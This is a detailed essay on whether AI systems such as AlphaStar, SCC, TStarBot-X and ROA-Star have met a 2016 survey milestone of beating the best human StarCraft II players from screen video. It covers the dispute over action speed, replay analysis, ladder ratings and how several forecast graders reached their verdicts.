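General agents have gone further with other commercial games. Ma and colleagues describe CRADLE, an earlier system that operated Red Dead Redemption 2, a large adventure game set in the Old West, using only screenshots and simulated keyboard and mouse actions. *VideoGameBench* (2025) tests whether vision-language models can finish popular games from raw screenshots. A person completed the first levels of a few of these games with only the information that the models get, which shows that the screenshots were enough to play those levels. An easier version of the test pauses the game while the model generates its next action. Work like this makes it more plausible that one program could handle both the screen and the controls, but a program fast enough for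 an adventure game may be too slow against a StarCraft professional.

In early 2019 Korzekwa asked friends, colleagues and members of an effective altruism group how long it would be before someone publicly showed an agent that received only screen pixels, acted at human speed and was clearly better than the best humans. The median forecast among 20 usable responses was two years. More than seven years later, no public system appears to play at a professional level from screen pixels alone, even without a limit on its speed. The published agents that play this way still lose most of their three-soldier battles, and the programs that have beaten strong humans in full matches all received the game in some easier form.

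## AlphaStar against professionals, and what the replays show

The survey's task, apart from the video condition, is to beat the best players at least half the time. AlphaStar played eleven games against two professionals in December 2018 and January 2019, and won ten. Whether those wins count as achieving the task depends partly on the game conditions and partly on whether AlphaStar won by making better decisions or by clicking faster.

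### The eleven games

TLO played first, on 12 December, and lost 5–0. He specialises in Zerg, but the agents had trained only for games of Protoss against Protoss, so he played Protoss. DeepMind put his Protoss at Grandmaster level, below the standard of his Zerg.

MaNa, a Protoss specialist, lost 5–0 a week later. DeepMind counted him among the ten strongest Protoss players. Vice's *DeepMind's 'StarCraft' Victory Was as Worrying as It Was Impressive* puts him 12th among Protoss players and 38th overall on the rating site Aligulac. By either ranking, he was a strong professional but not the best in the world.

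All the December games took place on one map, Catalyst. DeepMind said it kept to one race to save training time and reduce noise in its internal results, and that the same method would work for the other races.

DeepMind, however, entered a different agent in each game, drawn from the hundreds it had trained in its league, each with its own goals and favourite units. In an ordinary five-game match, a player who loses the first game can study what beat him and prepare an answer, but TLO and MaNa never played the same agent twice.

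The 5–0 result against MaNa was probably not luck, even though five games is a small sample. If each agent had only an even chance of beating him, a 5–0 score would happen about once in 32 matches.

MaNa's win came in a live broadcast on 24 January 2019, against a new agent that had to move a camera. He kept sending a flying transport to the edge of AlphaStar's base. AlphaStar marched its whole army back and forth in response, when it could have built a unit to shoot the transport down. Korzekwa considered three possible causes of the loss:

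- *The camera.* The agent may not have coped with having to look around. It seemed worse than the December agents at handling events on opposite sides of the map, and less willing to split its army.
- *Too little training.* It had trained for only half as long as the agents that beat MaNa. It had about as much training as TLO's opponents, which lost 94% of their practice games against MaNa's.
- *Flaws that were there all along.* Perhaps every agent had weaknesses so obvious to people that a skilled player would find one within a few games, and MaNa found his in the sixth.

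Korzekwa suspected that the camera and the short training were the main causes of AlphaStar's loss, but he found the third explanation hard to dismiss. AlphaStar practised only against other agents, so if none of them used a certain trick, it never had to learn how to counter it. The December agents might have had the same weakness, and MaNa might have beaten them too if he had played them for longer.

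Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* concluded that AlphaStar lost as soon as DeepMind took away one of its superhuman advantages. A single loss can't support that conclusion, because the camera and the amount of training changed at the same time, and even a program that beats MaNa 80% of the time will lose one game in five to him. Silver said afterwards that it was hard to be sure whether the weakness came from the camera, the training or something else.

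### The dispute over speed

In its announcement, DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 APM in the December games, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react. The players' site Team Liquid repeated these figures in *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, and said DeepMind had restricted AlphaStar's speed to keep it in line with human professionals.

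Viewers found this hard to reconcile with the fourth game against MaNa. AlphaStar had built a large army of stalkers, walking units that can teleport a short distance. MaNa had eight immortals, which normally beat stalkers. AlphaStar surrounded him with three groups and fought with all of them at once, teleporting each damaged stalker out of range before it died. Most players can barely do this with one group. The commentator Kevin "RotterdaM" van der Kooi, a strong Protoss player, said "What we saw there, that's not human," according to Vice.

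Aleksi Pietikäinen wrote the best-known criticism. In the extract that Boing Boing published, he claimed that AlphaStar had played with superhuman speed and precision, and that DeepMind had tried and failed to prevent this, and most likely knew it had failed. He blamed "spam clicking", the human habit of giving needless commands, which he thought AlphaStar had learned from recorded matches and could not unlearn. On this theory, DeepMind had to set a high limit on actions per minute (APM) so that needless clicks would not use it up, and AlphaStar could use those actions for useful commands in battle.

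According to a summary of his essay in *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, a LessWrong forum discussion, AlphaStar exceeded 1,000 APM for five seconds at a time and 1,500 for fractions of a second. One reader there questioned the theory, arguing that AlphaStar's APM exaggerates its advantage if it was spam clicking during these bursts, and that if the clicks were useful, it had learned not to spam when it mattered.

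Vinyals replied to the critics that AlphaStar had a hard cap of 600 APM over any five seconds, 400 over 15, 320 over 30 and 300 over a minute. The game's counter counts some actions more than once, which may explain why viewers saw much higher numbers on screen. But the cap was looser than it sounds, because it allowed 50 actions in five seconds and AlphaStar could take them unevenly. If it took 40 of them in the first two seconds, it would be playing at 1,200 APM for that time. DeepMind had also based the limits on human statistics, which presumably included needless clicks.

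The average reaction time also hides variation. Silver explained that AlphaStar itself chose to wait for about 250 of the 350 milliseconds before looking at the game again. It could therefore look more often in a fight and less often in quiet periods, and still have the same average.

On 29 January DeepMind added to its announcement that TLO's APM looked so high because he used rapid-fire keys, which repeat a command while held down, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. It kept its conclusion that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than "superior click-rate, faster reaction times, or the raw interface", based on the good internal rating of the version with a camera. That rating is some evidence that the camera mattered little, but DeepMind reported no similar comparison between a fast agent and a slow one.

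### Korzekwa's replay study

DeepMind released replays of all the games. A replay is a list of the commands each player gave, which the game can use to reconstruct the match. Korzekwa expected these files to settle the dispute easily, and was surprised by how much work they took.

He started with the second game against MaNa. By the usual measures MaNa was faster. He averaged 270 APM to AlphaStar's 180, and his fastest five seconds reached 615 against AlphaStar's 495. (DeepMind's averages are higher for both, since they cover more games and may count actions differently.)

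But the two players were doing different things in their fastest moments. MaNa reached his peak early in the game, when little was happening, by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order. Korzekwa guessed that MaNa might have been warming up his fingers. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably won it the game. It was moving units into MaNa's base in a tight group, killing his weakest units first, and lifting others off the ground with a special ability, while keeping up production at home.

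Even useful commands can be easy to give quickly. Korzekwa looked at ten seconds in which Serral, then a top player, gave 100 commands, an average of 600 APM. Many of them were the same order to turn larvae into soldiers, which a player can repeat by holding down a key. With the right computer settings, holding down a key can produce 6,000 APM.

So Korzekwa needed to know how fast people are when they are fighting. He went about it in five steps:

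1. He asked StarCraft players on Reddit to name exceptionally fast professionals, and found 51 tournament replays with at least one of them.
2. He dropped files that no longer opened and matches that repeated players, races or maps he already had. He stopped when he seemed to have enough data, with 15 replays.
3. For each player, he used analysis software to find the three five-second windows with the highest APM, then watched those moments and judged whether the player was mainly fighting.
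4. He added two to four windows in which the player clearly was fighting, because the fastest moments often fell outside combat.
5. He examined AlphaStar's five December games against MaNa in the same way.

| Five-second windows | Human professionals | AlphaStar against MaNa |
|---|---|---|
| Outside combat | Often 550–600 APM | Not the source of its peaks |
| In combat | Mostly 200–350 APM, with some much higher | Above 400 APM 14 times, and above 500 six times |

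Korzekwa found that the fastest human fights included orders to train new units and repeated clicks as well as combat. He could not say with confidence that any human had passed 400–450 APM on fighting alone. One professional won his match with a top combat burst of only 215 APM, though Korzekwa may have missed a faster one. In every game AlphaStar won against MaNa, its fastest burst reached nearly 500 APM or more.

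In five seconds, a player can issue about 29 commands at 350 APM and 42 at 500 APM. The real gap was wider, because Korzekwa found no wasted clicks in AlphaStar's bursts and AlphaStar never missed its target.

### How much the study can bear

Korzekwa listed five weaknesses in his method. His choice of players relied on a few Reddit users and some friends. He decided by eye whether a player was fighting, and he is not an expert on the game. The software's timing of events was sometimes off by a few seconds, which matters a great deal when each window lasts five seconds. The window length was somewhat arbitrary. The software left out some actions, such as camera movements, and he had not checked exactly which.

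Some of these errors probably made the humans look faster than they were. He had sought out fast players, and a misplaced window could pick up a burst of easy commands from just before or after a fight. But he looked at only a few fights per player, so he could have missed the fastest one and made the humans look slower. He also compared AlphaStar's Protoss games with human games between various races. Stalkers reward rapid individual control more than most units do, so a human Protoss player in the same kind of battle might also give more commands than the typical professional in his sample.

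None of this is likely to erase the difference. AlphaStar could fight faster than the professionals in the sample, and it did so at moments that decided games. Korzekwa concluded that its advantage was large enough to have "substantially influenced the match". He thought AlphaStar probably won through speed, but that this was harder to prove than many critics believed.

MaNa's own account supports him. MaNa told players that unit control was the best part of AlphaStar's game, that AlphaStar had won whenever the two armies were of similar size, and that there had been few crucial decisions, so he attributed its victory to mechanics. He also praised its "very human style of gameplay" in DeepMind's announcement, but AlphaStar could have had both good tactics and superhuman control.

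But speed alone was not enough. David Choi, who helped design AlphaStar at DeepMind, noted in a 2020 thesis that earlier StarCraft programs had not beaten even strong casual players, although some gave tens of thousands of distinct commands a minute. AlphaStar beat professionals with a small fraction of that number. One participant in the LessWrong discussion wrote that in most of its fights, with six to ten units on each side, AlphaStar used about the same APM as MaNa but made better clicks.

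The obvious experiment is to have the same agents play the same professionals again at a lower cap, but DeepMind did not publish one. So we know that AlphaStar was faster in battle and that it made better decisions than any earlier program, but not whether it could have won on its decisions alone.

### What onlookers thought at the time

In his early 2019 poll, Korzekwa asked about the matches themselves as well as a future agent that plays from pixels. He received 22 replies and discarded two because the respondents failed an attention check. Five people who filled it out had ties to AI Impacts, his employer. On average, respondents rated their expertise in both StarCraft II and AI at just under 5 out of 10.

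The respondents thought the matches unfairly favoured AlphaStar. When asked to rate the importance of 12 factors in the result against MaNa, they rated AlphaStar's peak actions per minute (APM) and not having to move the camera highest, and the choice of map and professional player lowest. Some rated AlphaStar below the best humans, even though it had won every game in December.

AlphaStar's success did not surprise them much. Eight had expected it at around that time, seven later and one sooner, while four had no expectation. Their median guess for the stronger, pixel-based agent was two years, but the average, weighted by expertise, was a little under four because two people expected a much longer wait.

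The missed dates are evidence against these 20 people's forecasts, but they do not show whether the researchers' 2016 forecast was right. Korzekwa's question requires human speed, a public demonstration and clear superiority, while the survey requires only that a lab could win half its games. He wanted a description that would satisfy almost anyone, and he later said he had not worded the forecasting questions carefully enough to infer much from the answers.

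### Does the survey imply a speed limit?

The survey names no limit on speed, so a grader has to decide whether respondents would have taken one for granted.

The main reason to think so is that the game depends on human limits. Choi argued that changing how a player interacts with a game distorts the game. Chess with a microsecond to think, for example, would mostly test how efficiently someone had written the program. In StarCraft, immortals work well against stalkers because no human can move dozens of stalkers one by one. Against a player who can, the usual advice about what to build no longer holds. In *StarCraft II DeepMind demonstration Jan 24* (2019), a thread on a players' forum, one person called the result "almost a different game".

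Tournaments enforce something similar. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a paper on contests between people and game programs, cites a complaint that organisers have disqualified human players for using a mouse that performs a programmed series of actions. If a professional could not use such a device, it seems odd to let a machine have the equivalent.

The survey's description of StarCraft mentions long-term planning and hidden enemies. A program that wins on speed can skip the planning, so its win would teach us little about it, and everyone already knew that computers are fast. TLO told Rock Paper Shotgun that before DeepMind restricted AlphaStar, its play was "a little bit degenerate" and often relied on one type of unit and one perfectly executed attack. It tried a wider range of strategies soon after the limits came in.

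But speed is part of being good at StarCraft. Another player in the forum thread found it funny that people call it the highest level of play when a Korean professional wins through superior mechanical skill, but call it stupid when an AI does. A former semi-professional went further, arguing in a reply to Korzekwa that people can physically click as fast as AlphaStar, as MaNa's idle bursts prove, and that working out what to do slows them down in battle. On this view, quick control is quick thinking, the same ability that separates professionals from amateurs. He has a point about decisions, but MaNa's bursts were key presses that needed no aim, so they don't show that a person could click accurately on one stalker after another in three places at that rate, even with a perfect plan.

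The survey's laundry milestone asks for a robot as fast as a shop employee. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that the survey team mentioned speed whenever it mattered, because the milestone sets only a minimum speed, and the team may not have considered that a machine could be too fast.

The best argument against an implied limit is that nobody can say what it is. It could apply to the average over a match, to five seconds or to a single second, and to all commands or only those in combat. Korzekwa's figures would support a combat limit anywhere from 215 APM, with which a professional had won, to about 450, the most he thought a human might reach. AlphaStar's wins over MaNa would be ruled out by any limit in that range, but all of them are allowed under DeepMind's own limit of 600. A respondent in 2016 is very unlikely to have had any one of these numbers in mind.

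A literal reading therefore sets no limit on how fast the AI can act. This reading is easier to defend because it adds no conditions to the question. A grader could reasonably take "beat the best human players" to mean beating them at the game as humans play it, but should then state the speed limit and apply it to every system.

### Would an unrestricted AlphaStar beat anyone?

The December games fall short of the survey's task with or without a speed limit, because AlphaStar did not play from video and MaNa was not the world's best player. But a speed limit does affect how feasible the task is. Without one, a lab could make up for weak strategy with better control, and some people have claimed that AlphaStar with no cap would beat any human.

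This is plausible, because AlphaStar already won battles under its cap that MaNa should have won on paper, and a higher cap would let it do so more often. But nobody has published a test, and computation time would still limit AlphaStar's speed without the cap. Silver said that the network needed about 50 milliseconds to compute each action, which would limit it to about 1,200 APM unless DeepMind used faster hardware or a smaller network. The agents had also learned to play under the cap, so they would need more training to use the extra speed. More commands would not have helped the agent that lost in January if it still sent its whole army after one transport.

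A participant in the LessWrong discussion, however, thought the evidence was "pretty strong" that AlphaStar, at least with its view of the whole map, could beat humans under any APM cap that applied equally to both sides. If so, the speed dispute would hardly matter. Others replied that this was not at all clear, because AlphaStar's winning strategies depended on superb control and a few seconds of superhuman clicking can decide a game. An equal cap would also leave AlphaStar with its perfect aim. A writer in Game Developer, who had expected professional-level play to take several more years, thought further training could overcome AlphaStar's reliance on a single map, a single pairing of races and high APM limits. Korzekwa was less sure. He thought beating professionals at an undisputedly human speed might be very difficult, or might take only a couple more weeks of training.

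### Can any such match be fair?

Canaan and colleagues doubt that a fully fair match between a person and a program is possible. They start from a common view in sport, that a contest is unfair if something that should not affect the game substantially favours one side. Strength should not decide a chess match, but it should decide a weightlifting contest. They then list seven respects in which a person and a program may differ:

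- *Input*: what each can see.
- *Output*: how each can act, including speed and precision.
- *Experience*: how much each has played.
- *Knowledge*: what each has received from others, such as records of earlier games.
- *Computing power*: how much calculation each can do.
- *Psychology*: whether fear or tiredness affects their play.
- *Common sense*: what each knows about the world outside the game.

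AlphaStar differed from MaNa in all seven respects. DeepMind tried to narrow the gap in output by capping AlphaStar's actions, and the gap in input by restricting it to a camera view in January. It could do little about the other differences. Each agent had up to 200 years of practice, had learned from a huge collection of human games and never got nervous, but MaNa had a better understanding of what transports are for.

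When two people compete, organisers treat differences in input and output as matters of fairness, but praise a player for having more experience or steadier nerves. Greater experience and steadier nerves can look unfair in a machine. Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would need an artificial opponent essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human, with a human's history.

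Canaan and colleagues' argument is a good reason not to infer general human-level intelligence from a win at one game, which is the inference they mainly criticise. It matters less for grading the 2016 forecast, because the survey question is whether a machine can win from video, with no requirement that the match be fair. The argument also counts against reading "on fair terms" into the wording, since a grader who starts to equalise conditions has no clear point at which to stop. Canaan and colleagues still consider results with such advantages valuable, partly because researchers usually go on to remove the advantages.

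Players also don't normally demand perfect fairness. People who organise football between robots and humans can agree that a robot must not run much faster than a person, without requiring it to be like a person in every other way. But in StarCraft, a limit can look reasonable until someone sees the program play under it. DeepMind consulted TLO and Blizzard before it set the December cap, and viewers began to object when they saw AlphaStar control its stalkers.

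## The ladder trial, later systems and the meaning of "the best human players"

In the summer of 2019 DeepMind ran AlphaStar on the European ladder, with tighter limits than in December and against people who did not know they were playing a program. These conditions addressed several complaints about the exhibition matches, but the games provide less evidence about the very best players, whom the survey asked about.

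### The trial on the European ladder

Vinyals and colleagues entered three agents, one for each race. In July players learned that they could opt in to games against AlphaStar, and most did. The ladder's matchmaking system picked the opponents and maps. AlphaStar played from anonymous accounts because the team wanted the trial to be "like a blind experiment", Silver told Scientific American. DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had reached the top league "without any game restrictions". It played only four of the seven maps in use, but human players may also rule out up to three.

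AlphaStar now had to use a camera, and it could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. The December cap of 600 actions per minute (APM) had allowed 50 in the same time, though the two counts may not be directly comparable.

Vinyals and colleagues tested whether the tighter cap hid AlphaStar's real strength. In a smaller experiment, with one race on one map, they trained agents under different caps and had them play a fixed set of other agents. Agents with lower caps than AlphaStar's were much weaker. Agents with higher caps were also weaker, possibly because they spent more of their training refining unit control and less learning varied strategies. This is some evidence against the claim that AlphaStar would beat anyone if DeepMind removed the cap, although the opponents were programs and the training was shorter than in the main project.

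DeepMind tested the agents at three stages of training. Agents that had only imitated human matches reached an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of players. The second test came after 27 days of league training. After 50 games, players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, and saw actions in the replays that looked nearly impossible for a human. DeepMind stopped that test while the ratings were still rising, and spread the final games over several accounts.

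AlphaStar's final agents played 30 games with each race and won 61 of the 90. They earned ratings of 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg, which put AlphaStar above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players. Because the final test used several accounts, the team calculated the rating that best fit each agent's results instead of using the ladder's running rating. The team checked this method on TLO's last 200 matches and got a rating of 6,334, compared with 6,336 on the ladder.

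If the ladder's formula is right, thirty games leave a standard error of roughly 130 to 155 points in each rating, so the true rating could easily be 200 points higher or lower.

Unlike the December matches, the ladder trial tested AlphaStar with all three races on several maps against dozens of people, using one fixed agent per race instead of a new one for each game. At least while the accounts stayed secret, opponents could not prepare for AlphaStar or play differently out of curiosity about a machine. In an exhibition match, however, the organisers can choose a world-class opponent, who knows what he is facing and can look for the kinds of mistakes that programs make. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their trial does not directly measure how well AlphaStar would hold up against people who played it repeatedly and tried to exploit it.

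### From a rating to a chance of winning

Under the Elo formula used in chess, a player whose opponent is rated *d* points higher should win

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

of their games. A player who is 200 points behind should win 24%, and one who is 400 points behind should win 9%.

StarCraft's ladder uses a different scale, on which the same rating gap implies a smaller advantage. Under Blizzard's model, as reported by Vinyals and colleagues, a player rated *d* points below an opponent wins with a probability of approximately Φ(−*d*/568), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A player 200 points behind wins about 36% of games, and one 400 points behind wins about 24%. The results of AlphaStar and of human players rated above 6,000 followed this model closely, so it is the better one to use here.

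TLO's rating is a useful comparison because he was a professional but not one of the best in the world. The last column uses a hypothetical player rated 7,000 to show what happens against someone much stronger than TLO.

| Agent | Wins in 30 games | Rating | Expected wins against TLO's rating, ladder model | The same, Elo formula | Expected wins against a 7,000-rated player, ladder model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
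| Protoss | 25 | 6,275 | 46% | 41% | 10% |
| Terran | 18 | 6,048 | 31% | 16% | 5% |
| Zerg | 18 | 5,835 | 19% | 5% | 2% |

The ladder version would probably have won fewer than half its games against TLO, whom the December version beat 5–0 when he played a race other than his main one. When the ladder version plays Protoss, its expected win rate against him is close enough to 50% that error in the rating could put it on either side.

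We can also use the model to estimate how strong AlphaStar's opponents were from its win rates. An agent that wins 60% of its games is rated about 140 points above its opponents, and one that wins 25 out of 30 is about 550 points above them. AlphaStar's opponents must therefore have averaged between 5,700 and 5,900. It often met professionals, according to Scientific American, but most of its games were against people rated well below TLO.

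### The games against Serral

AlphaStar apparently beat Joona "Serral" Sotala in early November 2019. Serral had become world champion a year earlier, according to Upcomer's *Serral conquers StarCraft 2 WCS Finals at BlizzCon 2018* (2018). Summaries of AlphaStar's career usually say that it never beat the best player in the world, as Scientific American did on 30 October 2019, a few days before the apparent win.

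The evidence is thin, since DeepMind does not seem to have published an account of the games. The details come from a Team Liquid forum thread about the ladder results, where franzji (2019) posted a link to a video from BlizzCon, Blizzard's annual convention. One member, linking to posts by TLO, wrote that AlphaStar had won 4–1 with both sides playing Zerg. Another added that Serral could not use his own equipment or set up his hotkeys, the keys that a player assigns to groups of units and buildings. A third thought that one side had played Protoss.

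Professionals rely heavily on hotkeys, pressing them hundreds of times in a match without thinking. It is hard to know how much using somebody else's layout hurt Serral, but the conditions clearly favoured the program.

The score is also surprising given the ladder results. An agent as strong as the ladder version playing Zerg would have less than a 1% chance of winning at least four out of five games against someone with TLO's rating, and Serral was a much better player than TLO. Perhaps DeepMind had improved the agent since the trial or brought a less restricted one, or perhaps the unfamiliar equipment made Serral play much worse. Even without these doubts, five games are weak evidence, because a program with an even chance in each game would win four or more about 19% of the time.

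Serral may no longer have been champion, either. Upcomer's *Dark wins the StarCraft II WCS Global Finals at BlizzCon 2019* (2019) reports that another player, known as Dark, won the 2019 title at the same convention.

### Systems after AlphaStar

StarCraft AI kept advancing after DeepMind moved on. Two later systems have also beaten professionals, and one of them went through a harder test than AlphaStar did.

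*SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent from the Beijing company inspir.ai that plays Terran. Its setup resembled that of AlphaStar's first version. The agent won all its games against invited players ranked from Diamond, two leagues below Grandmaster, up to Grandmaster, who played five games each. At a live event it then beat two top professionals 2–0 each. The paper's main advance is efficiency. Each agent practised for the equivalent of 30 years of play, compared with up to 200 for AlphaStar, and learned from about a ninth as many human matches. However, the agent played only four games against professionals, and according to a later paper from Tencent, it had no APM limit and acted much faster than people.

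Tencent's TStarBot-X, from 2020, beat two Grandmasters and two Master players, none of them described as a leading professional. Han and colleagues did not limit its camera, and they report that it averaged 232 APM with a peak of 609. They could not place it on the official ladder because that requires Blizzard's permission.

The Tencent paper that criticises SCC's speed introduces the company's next system, ROA-Star. Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, set out in 2023 to fix a weakness in AlphaStar's training. When Huang and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar's league, the agents meant to expose weaknesses in the others gradually stopped finding any, probably because the main agent had become too strong for an opponent that was searching without direction. They made three changes:

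- They assigned some of the flaw-finding agents a particular human strategy to pursue. Some received strategies that already worked well for the main agent, so that they could perfect the details. Others received strategies that the main agent had hardly explored.
- They trained a separate part of the network to predict what the opponent was building out of sight.
- They rewarded agents for scouting whenever it made that prediction more accurate.

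ROA-Star trained for 50 days to play Protoss against Protoss on one map. It beat herO, second among Protoss professionals on the rating site Aligulac, by 3–2. It then played three other professionals, ranked 19th, 25th and 39th on the same list, drawing 10–10 with Jieshi, beating Cyan 12–8 and drawing 10–10 with MacSed. Huang and colleagues call the agent "superhuman", but 32 wins in 60 games against those three suggest that it was about as good as they were.

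Progress since 2019 has mostly been in reducing the resources a lab needs to reach professional level and in improving how well agents perform under repeated play. No agent has clearly beaten the best players. ROA-Star shows that at least one large company kept working on full matches against professionals after DeepMind stopped. Since ROA-Star, published agents have mostly played only against the game's built-in opponents, such as the "Very Hard" one that a language-model agent beat in *Reflection of Episodes* (2025).

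### Who counts as the best?

The survey's phrase "the best human Starcraft 2 players" could refer to anywhere from one person to a few hundred. If results from every AI system count, then under each reading at least one system has a winning record against those players.

| Reading | Most relevant results | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|
| The world champion | AlphaStar 4–1 against Serral | Forum record; unfamiliar equipment; Serral may have just lost the title |
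| The top handful | ROA-Star 3–2 against herO | Five games, with one race on one map |
| Professionals in general | AlphaStar 10–1 against TLO and MaNa; SCC 4–0; ROA-Star 32–28 | Superhuman speed in the first two; one race per system |
| All of Grandmaster | AlphaStar 61–29 on the ladder; TStarBot-X 11–1 | Most ladder opponents were not leading professionals |

None of these systems played from video, so the table bears only on the words "best" and "beat".

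The champion reading is the hardest to defend from the wording, because "players" is plural. It also makes the verdict depend on who won a tournament that year. At the other extreme, many Grandmaster players are strong amateurs whom a professional would expect to beat easily, so hardly anyone would call them the best in the world.

It is more tempting to read "the best human players" as "professionals in general", and people often do so without noticing. DeepMind called TLO and MaNa "two of the world's top players". AI Impacts was more careful, placing MaNa 13th in the 2018 World Championship Series Circuit. It wrote that AlphaStar's win over him suggested a "broadly high professional level" but did not show that AlphaStar was the stronger player in general. Beating the 13th-best player in one circuit is a remarkable result for a program, but there are at least a dozen better players it has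 not faced.

The remaining reading of "the best human players" is the top handful, which is probably closest to what respondents had in mind. They answered a few weeks after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who was one of the strongest Go players in the world but not the top-ranked one. A comparable result in StarCraft would be a convincing win over someone like Serral, Dark or herO under ordinary tournament conditions. The nearest result to that is ROA-Star's five-game series against herO, which ended with an almost even score.

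The survey requires wins only "at least 50% of the time", so a program that wins exactly half its games against the top handful of players meets that standard, even if nobody would say it had mastered the game. Showing that its true win rate is 50% and not 35% takes far more than five games.

### What "at least 50% of the time" requires

A program with an even chance in every game would win ten in a row once in 1,024 attempts on average, so ten straight wins look decisive. They even seem to show more than the survey requires, because a program needs a true win rate of about 74% to have a one-in-twenty chance of winning ten in a row.

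This calculation assumes that the games are independent and that the program's chance of winning stays the same. AlphaStar's ten wins in December 2018 came against only two people, one of whom wasn't playing his usual race, so they are not ten independent samples of the best players. DeepMind also changed the agent after every game. The ten wins are good evidence that an unfamiliar agent could beat those two players at a first meeting, but they aren't evidence of what would happen at a tenth.

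A repeatable exploit, which keeps working because the program doesn't adapt between games, completely violates the assumption. Suppose a program wins 90% of its games against a professional until he finds such an exploit after the fifth game, and 10% afterwards.

| Length of the series | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|
| 5 games | 90% |
| 10 games | 50% |
| 20 games | 30% |
| 100 games | 14% |

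The same program playing the same person passes the survey's test easily over five games, narrowly over ten, and fails badly over a hundred. It has a 59% chance of winning all of the first five games, so a clean sweep in a short match is not evidence that the trick doesn't exist.

People found tricks that worked on AlphaStar. MaNa used the transport in January, and Huang and colleagues point to released ladder replays in which Grandmasters easily beat it with a "cannon rush", an opening in which a player builds defensive turrets beside the opponent's base in the first minutes of the game. AlphaStar rarely scouted, so it reacted too late. One poster in the Team Liquid thread, who had watched the same replays, thought it would fall for the same trick again and again. Human professionals fall for tricks too, but usually only a few times for each one.

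Ratings are bad at revealing this weakness. An Elo-type rating gives each player a single number, which works well if a player who beats strong opponents also beats weaker ones. But in StarCraft, strategy A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million such loops among the agents in AlphaStar's league, though only around 200 involved the main agents alone. League training evidently made the main agents much more consistent, at least against other programs.

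Researchers can measure the problem by looking at an agent's worst match-up as well as its average. *AlphaStar Unplugged* measures "robustness" by an agent's lowest win rate against any opponent in a reference set. (The printed formula subtracts this figure from one, apparently by mistake, since the paper treats higher scores as better.) Huang and colleagues trained their own copy of AlphaStar for ten days and played it against every agent from two leagues. It won 70.2% of its games on average, but just 1% against its toughest opponent. After the same amount of training, ROA-Star won 84.1% on average and 44% against its toughest opponent. The copy was built by a rival team and is not DeepMind's agent, but it shows that a program can look strong on average and still lose nearly every game to a particular opponent.

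Huang and colleagues tried to test for this with people in the 20-game series against professionals. They encouraged each player to try different methods and look for weaknesses. ROA-Star led all three at first, but its win rate fell as they learned more about it. It still finished with at least 50% against each player, and the team took this as a sign that nobody had found a strategy that would keep beating it.

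But the reported win rate covers the whole series, so it lags behind the most recent results. If ROA-Star was ahead of Jieshi and MacSed early on and finished level with both, it must have lost more than half of its later games against them. For example, if it won seven of the first ten, it won only three of the last ten. Twenty games are also too few to measure a win rate precisely, since a 10–10 score is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%. The series show that ROA-Star could win half of 20 games against strong professionals who were trying to work it out, but nobody seems to have tested whether it could do the same over the next 20.

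## How graders decided, and how much their decision changed

At least four people put a judgement on StarCraft in writing between 2019 and 2023, and two of them gave more than one.

| Grader | Judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Korzekwa, September 2019 | Not yet resolved | AlphaStar did not play from a video of the screen |
| AI Impacts, October 2020 | "Superhuman" from 2018 | AlphaStar beat MaNa |
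| Levermore, 1 March 2023 | Achieved | Apparently, that AlphaStar beat professionals |
| Levermore, 3 March 2023 | Not achieved | "The best players" means the very best |
| Alexander, 2023 | Not achieved | AlphaStar did not beat the champions |
| A reader of Levermore's review, 2023 | Either is reasonable | It depends on speed limits and on "feasible" |

None of them disputed the match results. They disagreed because each gave weight to different words in the question.

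Korzekwa's "not yet resolved" is milder than "false". Writing three years after the survey, he thought the respondents' even odds for 2021 still looked reasonable. He was also the main author of the 2020 page, which does not address the survey question. Its table dates the end of the "beginner to superhuman" range to 2018, but its text claims only that AlphaStar reached a high professional level, and adds that AlphaStar would compare less well if it could not give commands faster than a person. Someone who copied the table without the text would think Korzekwa had changed his mind.

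Levermore changed his mind because of a comment from Alexander, who was grading the same forecasts for his own article. Alexander objected that AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of players but not the champions, and that he had heard of no progress since 2019. He granted that a year of concerted effort might be enough, but thought this too speculative to count. Levermore replied that "the best human players" could mean professionals, whom AlphaStar had beaten more than half the time, but probably meant the very best. He added that AlphaStar had won only two thirds of its games against Serral, who played under heavy restrictions.

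Two thirds is more than the survey's 50%, so Levermore must have rejected those games because of the restrictions, not the score. The score is also uncertain, since forum members recorded it as 4–1.

The reason he gave does not involve the video condition, though he knew about it, because he quoted it in the same discussion while arguing about another task. If he had applied it strictly, he could have marked StarCraft "false" from the start, without asking who the best players were. Alexander did not rely on it either, and in his table he shortened the task to "Beat the best human Starcraft players".

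Korzekwa, Alexander and Levermore all ended up declining to call the task achieved, but for different reasons, so new evidence could divide them again. If a program that reads unit lists beat Serral in a long match under tournament conditions, then given their stated reasons, Alexander and Levermore would have to mark the task achieved, while Korzekwa would still be waiting for a program that plays from the screen.

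The reader who accepted either answer thought DeepMind had capped AlphaStar's speed because a computer that wins by being fast is boring. He saw no reason why an uncapped version couldn't beat the best humans. He thought the verdict depended mostly on whether the forecast implied a realistic speed limit and on how much a grader requires before calling something feasible.

### Alexander's three judges

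Alexander wrote that he had graded the list "as best I can", which suggests that he worked alone, but later in the article he mentions three judges. All three agreed that Pluribus, a poker program from 2019, had met the poker milestone, and the judges ruled that ChatGPT had met five others. Neither the article nor *"Through A Glass Darkly" In Asterisk Magazine*, his blog post announcing it, names the judges or explains how they settled disagreements. Nothing he reports about the judges concerns StarCraft.

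Three people are known to have compared verdicts in early 2023: Alexander, Levermore and Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts. They may have been the judges, but none of them seems to have said so.

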